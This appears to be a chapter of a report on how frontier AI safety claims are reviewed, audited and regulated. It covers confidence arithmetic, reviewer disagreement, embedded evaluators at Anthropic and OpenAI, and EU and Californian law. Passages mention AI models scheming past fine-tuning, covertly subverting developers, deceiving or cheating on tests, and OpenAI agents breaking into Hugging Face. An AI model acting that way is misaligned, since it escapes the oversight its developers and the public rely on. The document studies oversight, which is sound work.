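Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this arithmetic to part of the cyber inability template. They filled in the branch on novel attacks with hypothetical details, including a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. The argument has seven components, including the side-claims that connect these steps to their evidence. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. If the argument had 100 components,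 the reviewer would need to be about 99.95% confident in each.

It seems hard to justify 99.3% confidence that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in this fragment, which is much smaller than a whole safety case.

Multiplying probabilities also penalises thorough writers. Someone who replaces one vague claim with ten precise ones gives reviewers more to check but usually gets a lower score. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method Barrett and colleagues used, let reviewers raise the result by hand to compensate. This brings back the personal judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit.

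### Altering the worked examples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of the many other ways to calculate confidence. The methods' proponents had mostly illustrated each one with a single worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the facts while keeping the proponents' weights and formulas as far as possible. Nine methods gave implausible results, and the other three had no worked example suitable for the test.

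| What they supposed | What the method reported |
|---|---|
| The evidence on one of 21 hazards is strongly unfavourable | Support for the claim of safety falls only from 0.80 to 0.77 |
| The same system and evidence, but with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | Support falls to 0.08 |
| Trust in the completeness of the hazard list drops from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90% to 86% |
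| Two engineers known to be incompetent compile and check the hazard log | Trust in the log can still be "very high" |

The first two rows come from the same method. The method would have been dangerous for the Nimrod, because good evidence on many hazards could have hidden the lack of evidence on H73, the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Its verdict also depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards, which has no effect on whether the system is safe.

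Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because its formulas are cautious and reviewers calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. Multiplication does deal with the first row, since a product of probabilities can't be higher than the lowest of them, but it has trouble with the second. If a reviewer is 99% confident that engineers have controlled one hazard, and then splits that hazard into 19 parts at 99% each, the combined confidence falls to 83% although nothing about the system has changed. An analyst can avoid this by allowing for the evidence the parts share, but then has to estimate how much they share.

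### Whether it helps to leave the numbers out

Defenders of numerical confidence can reply that a reviewer who avoids numbers faces the same uncertainty and merely hides it. Two reviewers might both write "high confidence" beside each of an argument's ten independent links, one meaning 80% and the other 99%. The first should then give the whole argument an 11% chance of holding, and the second a 90% chance. They would discover the disagreement only if they wrote down the numbers.

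This is a good reason to ask reviewers for estimates, but it doesn't show that anyone should base a release decision on the calculated total. Graydon and Holloway warn that a number can make a poor judgement look precise. A manager who reads "93% confidence" may ask fewer questions than one who reads "we think so, but the monitoring is untested". Practitioners seem to share the worry. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

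The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on next. If the estimates for three links are 99%, 98% and 70%, the third needs attention, even if all three are somewhat wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this use, and say the absolute values their method gives for high-level claims mean little.

Barrett and colleagues generated risk estimates by prompting 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to answer as experts such as economists or policy analysts. Each copy was given the others' answers and could revise its own over as many as five rounds. The resulting estimates were a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace the developer's monitoring and a 19% chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. Ten repetitions gave similar figures.

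This kind of consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. They suggest also testing whether a method gives similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system, and whether systems with low scores go on to have more accidents. Barrett and colleagues checked their panel against 100 forecasting questions with known answers and got encouraging results, but predicting news events is a different task from judging a safety case.

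### Two reviewers, 29 fallacies

People reviewing arguments without a formula aren't very consistent either. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated how well premises supported conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The students' ratings differed from a formula's by about as much. However, the researchers had used the same students' answers to tune the formula, which makes it look better than it is.

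Experienced reviewers can also disagree about which steps in an argument are bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two members of their team separately read three real safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. One case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. In nine pages of diagrams from that case, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18. Only four of these were the same, out of 29 different fallacies in total.

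All four were of one type, in which the evidence doesn't bear on the claim it is meant to support. For example, one claim in the case was that there was sufficient direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that it would work. The two reviewers found 13 fallacies of other types and agreed on none of them. Both noticed ambiguous language, but in different places.

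The reviewers disagreed partly because the case repeated one weak inference many times, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to collect more fallacies, not to measure agreement. Both reviewers were looking for faults in the reasoning and weren't judging whether the airspace would be safe. Two of the three safety cases were preliminary, so their authors might have fixed some of the problems later.

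The second case, on managing all of Europe's airspace, gives a rough idea of how much two reviewers can miss. One found ten fallacies and the other eight, with four in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies here. The reviewers found 14 between them, so both would have missed about six. The formula assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find. Some seem likely to be harder to find than others, in which case the number missed is probably higher.

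The third case, on burying radioactive waste in clay in Switzerland, did much better in review. One reviewer found nothing wrong. The other marked three passages as flawed, but both later agreed that the reasoning in one of them was sound. So reviewers can recognise a stronger argument even when they disagree about the details of a weaker one.

### What an argument uncovered at CERN

Building an argument might reveal problems that people miss when they read a finished one. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues tried this on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. When the collider's machine protection system detects signs that the particle beams are becoming unstable, it steers them into a large graphite block before they can damage the machine.

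Four people spent about three months building an assurance case from public documents. They used a notation whose diagrams include defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. The finished case had 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters, and took 91.9 working days. That effort is small compared with a protection system that cost about $200 million, but a frontier AI developer may release a new model in the same time.

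The team classed 15 of the doubts as unresolved or unexplored in the documents they had. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case and explained how CERN had dealt with five of them. They confirmed that the other ten were relevant and that the documents didn't cover them in detail. CERN's engineers may have known about these ten without publishing the details, so the review doesn't show that CERN had overlooked ten dangers.

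The defeaters were particularly useful for exposing connections between parts of the system. For example, the claim that the absorbers would safely take up stray particles depends on how densely the particles are packed, which the beam dumping system doesn't control. The team found six such dependencies between branches of the argument, all while following up a defeater. The European airspace case, by contrast, included arguments that each region was safe but didn't consider what happens when an aircraft passes from one to the next, an omission that both of Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers noticed.

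Viger and colleagues calculate that they found 94% of the relevant doubts, because the experts confirmed 102 and identified only six that the team had missed or misjudged. That figure is probably too high, because the experts were reading an argument that somebody else had already organised, and the calculation omits any doubt that neither group thought of. Three of the four builders also work for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

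The study had no comparison group either. The same engineers might have found as many doubts by spending 92 days on a hazard checklist, or on reading the documents and asking awkward questions. The study is good evidence that skilled people can find real gaps while they build an argument, but it can't show how much building the argument helped.

### Clear layouts and reassuring citations

People who use assurance cases often say the structure helps. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, including two assessors from a US federal agency. Seven said a clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. One safety specialist said writing the argument down made him notice assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them.

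The same people rated finding their way around large cases as the most serious difficulty. Some also worried that letting manufacturers choose their own arguments allowed them to leave things out. Cheng and colleagues had invited 45 people, and those who accepted may have been more enthusiastic than the rest. The interviews also recorded opinions and did not measure performance. An assessor who finds a diagram easy to follow may spot a weak step sooner, or may accept the conclusion sooner because the diagram looks tidy.

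Research on citations gives some reason to worry that reviewers may mistake weak support for strong. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The participants weren't professional reviewers, and people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. Still, a safety case is full of references to test reports and logs, and a busy reviewer who opens few of them could be reassured in the same way.

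### Software as a reviewer

Software can check a long safety argument without getting tired. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, proposed using software to look for fallacies because manual review required expensive expertise. Language models have made the idea much more practical.

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a simpler kind of review. The models had to judge whether three real sets of company security policies covered each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of information security controls. Certified auditors had already answered the same questions and found that 21 controls conformed in one set, 55 in another, and all 93 in the third.

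This mix makes simple agreement misleading, because a program that always answered "conforms" would agree with the auditors on 169 of the 279 questions, or 61%. Negi and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on controls that conform and controls that don't. That program would score 50% on this measure. The best of the eight models, Granite 4.1 8B, scored 75%, and four scored below 60%.

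The team chose small models, with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, because they run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. These models' scores are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. It is also unclear what a good score would be, since Negi and colleagues don't report how often two auditors would agree.

The prompt contained both the standard's requirement and extracts from the company's policy, and several models confused the two. One reported that a policy dealt with data masking (hiding sensitive details in records) when only the requirement mentioned it. The models' stated confidence did not help catch such errors. One model gave the same confidence score, 65, to a right answer and a wrong one.

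The test covered only what the policies say, not whether anybody follows them.

#### When a record exists but something is missing

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures a related mistake, treating the existence of a record as proof that the record is sufficient. The benchmark has 64 invented cases in which an AI agent makes a decision and leaves a record. The reviewer judges whether the record is sufficient to answer questions such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. In most cases Solozobov deliberately damaged the evidence, for instance by deleting the approval or making two entries disagree about who acted. Only eight of the 64 records are sufficient.

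Solozobov tested fixed rules, not AI models. A rule that accepts any case with a trace of the agent's activity wrongly treated the evidence as sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases (75%). A rule that looks for a ledger entry did so in 50%. Two stricter rules made no such mistakes. One requires four kinds of document together, and the other checks that each type of record is complete and valid by its own standards.

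The percentages depend on how Solozobov built the cases, so they don't show how often real reviewers or companies make this mistake. The benchmark also counts wrongly rejected cases, because a rule that rejected everything would never overclaim. Solozobov's own scoring program accepted exactly the right eight cases but classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It detected that a case had a problem much more reliably than it identified the problem, which an engineer needs to know to repair the evidence.

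The study's design is more valuable than its scores. Solozobov damaged the records on purpose, so the study has an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Neither Greenwell and colleagues nor Viger and colleagues had such a key, so they could not count the faults that everyone missed.

### An experiment with planted faults

The same approach could show whether an explicit argument helps reviewers. Researchers would write safety cases for two invented AI systems and have independent engineers plant ten faults in each, such as:

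- a test report about an earlier version of the model
- a citation to a real record that has nothing to do with the claim
- two tests presented as independent although they share a doubtful assumption
- a serious hazard that the case never mentions

Each reviewer would examine both systems. For one, they would get a full argument as a diagram with the reasoning written beside it. For the other, they would get an ordinary report with the same facts and records attached. Which system had the argument and which came first would be random, and the reviewer would have equal time for each.

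If reviewers found 40% of the faults without an argument and 50% with one, about 40 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a manageable number, though they would need real experience of reviewing. Other reviewers should get versions without planted faults to show how often they object to sound reasoning.

The researchers should count different kinds of fault separately. A reviewer can question a report on the wrong version of a model because the report appears in the diagram, but a missing hazard doesn't appear there. Suppose the argument led reviewers to detect 70% of visible faults instead of 50%, but only 10% of missing hazards instead of 30%. With equal numbers of each, the average would stay at 40%, and the experiment would seem to show that arguments make no difference.

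Reviewers should also say whether they would approve release, since finding faults protects no one if they approve the system anyway. They should state how confident they are that the claim is true, too. These confidence figures would give a fair test of numerical methods, since they should be lower for the damaged cases than for the sound ones.

Current frontier models could take the same test at little cost, provided the cases are too new to be in their training data. Researchers would want to know which faults the models miss as well as how many. If a person misses half the faults and a model misses 30%, the two together miss 15% when their mistakes are independent. But if the person also misses everything the model misses, the two together miss 30%, which is no better than the model alone.

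## Who may inspect the evidence and who answers for a false claim

Even skilled reviewers can find weak links only in evidence they are allowed to see. The public trace for GPT-6.2's biological rating ended at deliberations inside OpenAI, and many other traces end sooner. Beyond that point, a reader has to trust either the company or an inspector who has seen some of the internal evidence. But an inspector may see too little or may not be free to publish, and a company that faces no penalty for a false claim has less reason to correct it.

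Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the company's case for using inspectors rather than publishing all the evidence. Inspectors would see evidence too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of an inspector's conclusion depends on what the inspector could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The levels describe the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

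| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyber attacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
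| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, past incidents, interviews across several teams | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. The internals of every model, training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
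| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

For the invented cyber claim, an AAL-1 auditor could run new break-in exercises but would mostly have to trust the company's account of its own 20 attempts. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of those attempts and check that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor should also be able to detect cherry-picking, so AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably find an alarming test that the company left out, although a company determined to hide the test might still succeed.

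Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

These are informed judgements about what each kind of audit ought to catch. Planting faults in a company's records would test those judgements. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this sort of assessment and would benefit from demand for it.

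### What METR changed in a risk report

METR had reviewed Anthropic's documents for some time before its staff began working inside the company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material, and agreed with the conclusion but not with the support for it.

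Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

The small sample is a more serious fault than counting a blank answer as a "no", as a hypothetical survey shows. Suppose 15 people say that the model can't do their job and a sixteenth leaves the question blank. With 15 answers and no "yes", up to 18% of all staff could still think the model can do their job, at 95% confidence. Counting the blank as a "no" lowers that limit only to 17%.

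METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and that speedup could also be dangerous.

Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

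METR published one review of the report it first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, which it expected to appear in the public report. METR (2026) had done the same in March with two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This practice is useful because someone who saw only a corrected report would not learn that a missing answer had once counted as evidence of safety.

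### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they may publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

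Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much redactions can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed older terms. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

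METR looked much deeper into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

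The review with the weaker publication rights was published in full, while the one based on deeper access was published with large gaps. An inspector who sees more secrets has more to leave out, so better access can improve the inspector's judgement while leaving readers less able to check it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the access revealed. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate a little under two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

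The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, and an outsider couldn't have learned this from the public report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

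METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That makes METR's independence important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where such ties could disqualify an auditor, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

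The February review is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a narrower task than METR's team at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

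| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training through rewards), including failures that existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
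| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to tracing a safety claim. Apollo will examine four statements, including that "training did not incentivize subversion" and that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable.

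Another rule covers what Apollo hears from staff. If an engineer mentioned that the company dropped a test after a model failed it, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over what may be the only evidence that a test was dropped. An attestation does at least make OpenAI answerable for the statement.

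Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, and it approves the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

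That restriction removes some of the public benefit of having evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't catch dangers that arise earlier. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers of Transluce's report will learn about released models, but some of the greatest risks may come from models OpenAI hasn't released.

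*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but if the problem is a misleading safety claim, people go on relying on the claim in the meantime.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but calls the pilot a first step and expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Its access to safety case documents and to transcripts of past training and test runs resembles AAL-2, while the six-week duration is closer to AAL-1.

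### Whether companies act on the findings

Inspection protects nobody if the company ignores the findings. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

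The team classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of them, or 86%, the company had published no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was something like a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those led to binding action.

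The 86% may overstate how often companies did nothing, because a developer may fix a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator. OpenAI, for example, responded within weeks to SecureBio's finding about refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without a proper response would fall to 43%, but the public record would look the same.

A customer who reads about a serious fault in a model can't find out whether the fault is still there, which is itself a failure of tracing. The Belfer team suggests formal procedures for responding, verifying repairs and following up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A public list of each finding and the company's reply would be a cheap first step.

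### Inspectors with legal powers

Regulators can inspect evidence without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers as demanding documents under Article 91, running its own evaluations under Article 92 and requesting corrective measures under Article 93.

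The Commission can order an evaluation under Article 92 only if the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can go as far as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

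The Act also gives companies a strong reason to make their documents accurate, even if the public may never see them. A provider that intentionally or negligently gives inspectors incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

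Martino Lena considers such access necessary but insufficient, because providers still define much of what the Office is checking. In testing GPT-6 Astra's abilities, for example, OpenAI counted some refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a dangerous task may be able to do it. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, which accepts a risk of overestimating the model's abilities to avoid underestimating them. Martino Lena wants the Office to list publicly the points where developers make such choices and require developers to explain each one.

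Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The teams would have daily access, as METR does at Anthropic, and powers that a company can't withdraw.

### What California forbids

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

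Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine.

The law also helps an investigator trace a claim. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical risks who report a serious danger. These employees may already know where the evidence is.

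The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a beginning and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so gaps in California's approach could spread. Without people who can judge the evidence, the Attorney General would have trouble showing that a technical claim was false.

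### When a claim needs a reasonable basis

A violation is easier to prove under American advertising law than under SB 53, where the statement must be false or misleading. Under a rule that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied since the 1970s, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser without one has deceived its customers even if the claim turns out to be true, so the FTC can act on a claim that is merely unsupported. Singh drew the same distinction between false and unsupported claims when auditing claims about compressed models.

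What counts as a reasonable basis depends on the product, the claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and how much evidence experts would expect. An advertiser that claims to have a particular kind of proof must have it. If a company advertised "tests prove that our model can't break into business networks", 20 failed attempts on one simulated network would be a poor basis, because a model that succeeds one time in seven could still fail 20 times in a row.

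Authorities have already used such laws against sellers of AI:

- **Workado.** In 2025 the FTC alleged that the company had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests had put it at 53% on general writing. Workado settled without admitting or denying this.
- **Pieces Technologies.** In 2024 the Texas Attorney General alleged that this maker of hospital software had probably advertised inaccurate error rates, including fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

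No court found in either case that the company had deceived anyone. A complaint contains allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them unproven. Someone tracing a claim can use the documents to learn what evidence the authorities asked for, but shouldn't cite them as proof that the claim was false.

Often only the government has the right to demand evidence for a claim. California lets its Attorney General and other public prosecutors require advertisers to substantiate factual claims. In 2003 a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs have no such right and must prove the claim false. A customer who suspects that a safety claim lacks evidence may therefore do better to complain to a prosecutor than to sue.

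These laws work best on precise claims. Workado's 98% claim was easy to check against a test, whereas "our safest model yet" may be exempt as ordinary sales talk. A cautious lawyer could respond by removing the numbers from a system card, which would lower the company's legal risk but make the card's claims less useful to everyone else.

### Claims too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks vagueness is already the main problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. On the risk of losing control of AI, companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also lack settled ways to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

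Cotra would therefore have investigators work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge the reasoning for themselves. Other companies could copy methods that work, and outsiders could tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

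*Frontier AI Auditing* anticipated part of this objection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, not just confirm a company's choices, and to judge the company's practices against outside standards as well as its own claims. They also doubt that publication can do as much as Cotra hopes, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

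METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was precise enough for an inspector to compare with private figures, and readers with only public material could not have found the difference. But Anthropic redacted so much that outside scientists can't properly check METR's own estimate, which is the situation Cotra wants to avoid.

Cotra is right about the vaguest claims. Even an inspector with full access to a company's building and documents couldn't verify that the company "aligns with" NIST's framework, because nobody has settled what that requires. The inspector could only replace the claim with a more precise one.

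### Testing whether access improves claims

A developer with embedded evaluators could test whether they improve its safety claims. Before each release, the developer would list the safety claims in its draft system card and choose half at random. The evaluators would trace those claims to the evidence and tell the developer which to correct. The developer would publish the card as usual and keep the drafts.

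A separate panel with access to the same evidence would then judge every published claim without knowing which ones the evaluators had examined. If 40% of the unexamined claims and 20% of the examined ones went beyond their evidence, about 80 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the panel would need more claims, because those in one card tend to share tests and authors, and several developers might have to pool their cards.

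The comparison could understate the benefit, since staff who know an evaluator might check any claim may write every claim more carefully. The panel should therefore also judge some cards from before the evaluators arrived. It should record which corrections the company refused and which passages the company redacted.

Counting only overclaims would reward a company for saying less. If the evaluators objected to "the model failed in 20 attempts" and the company changed it to "we tested the model extensively", the number of overclaims might fall, but readers would lose the only useful fact. So the panel would also have to count how many published claims are precise enough for a test to disprove.
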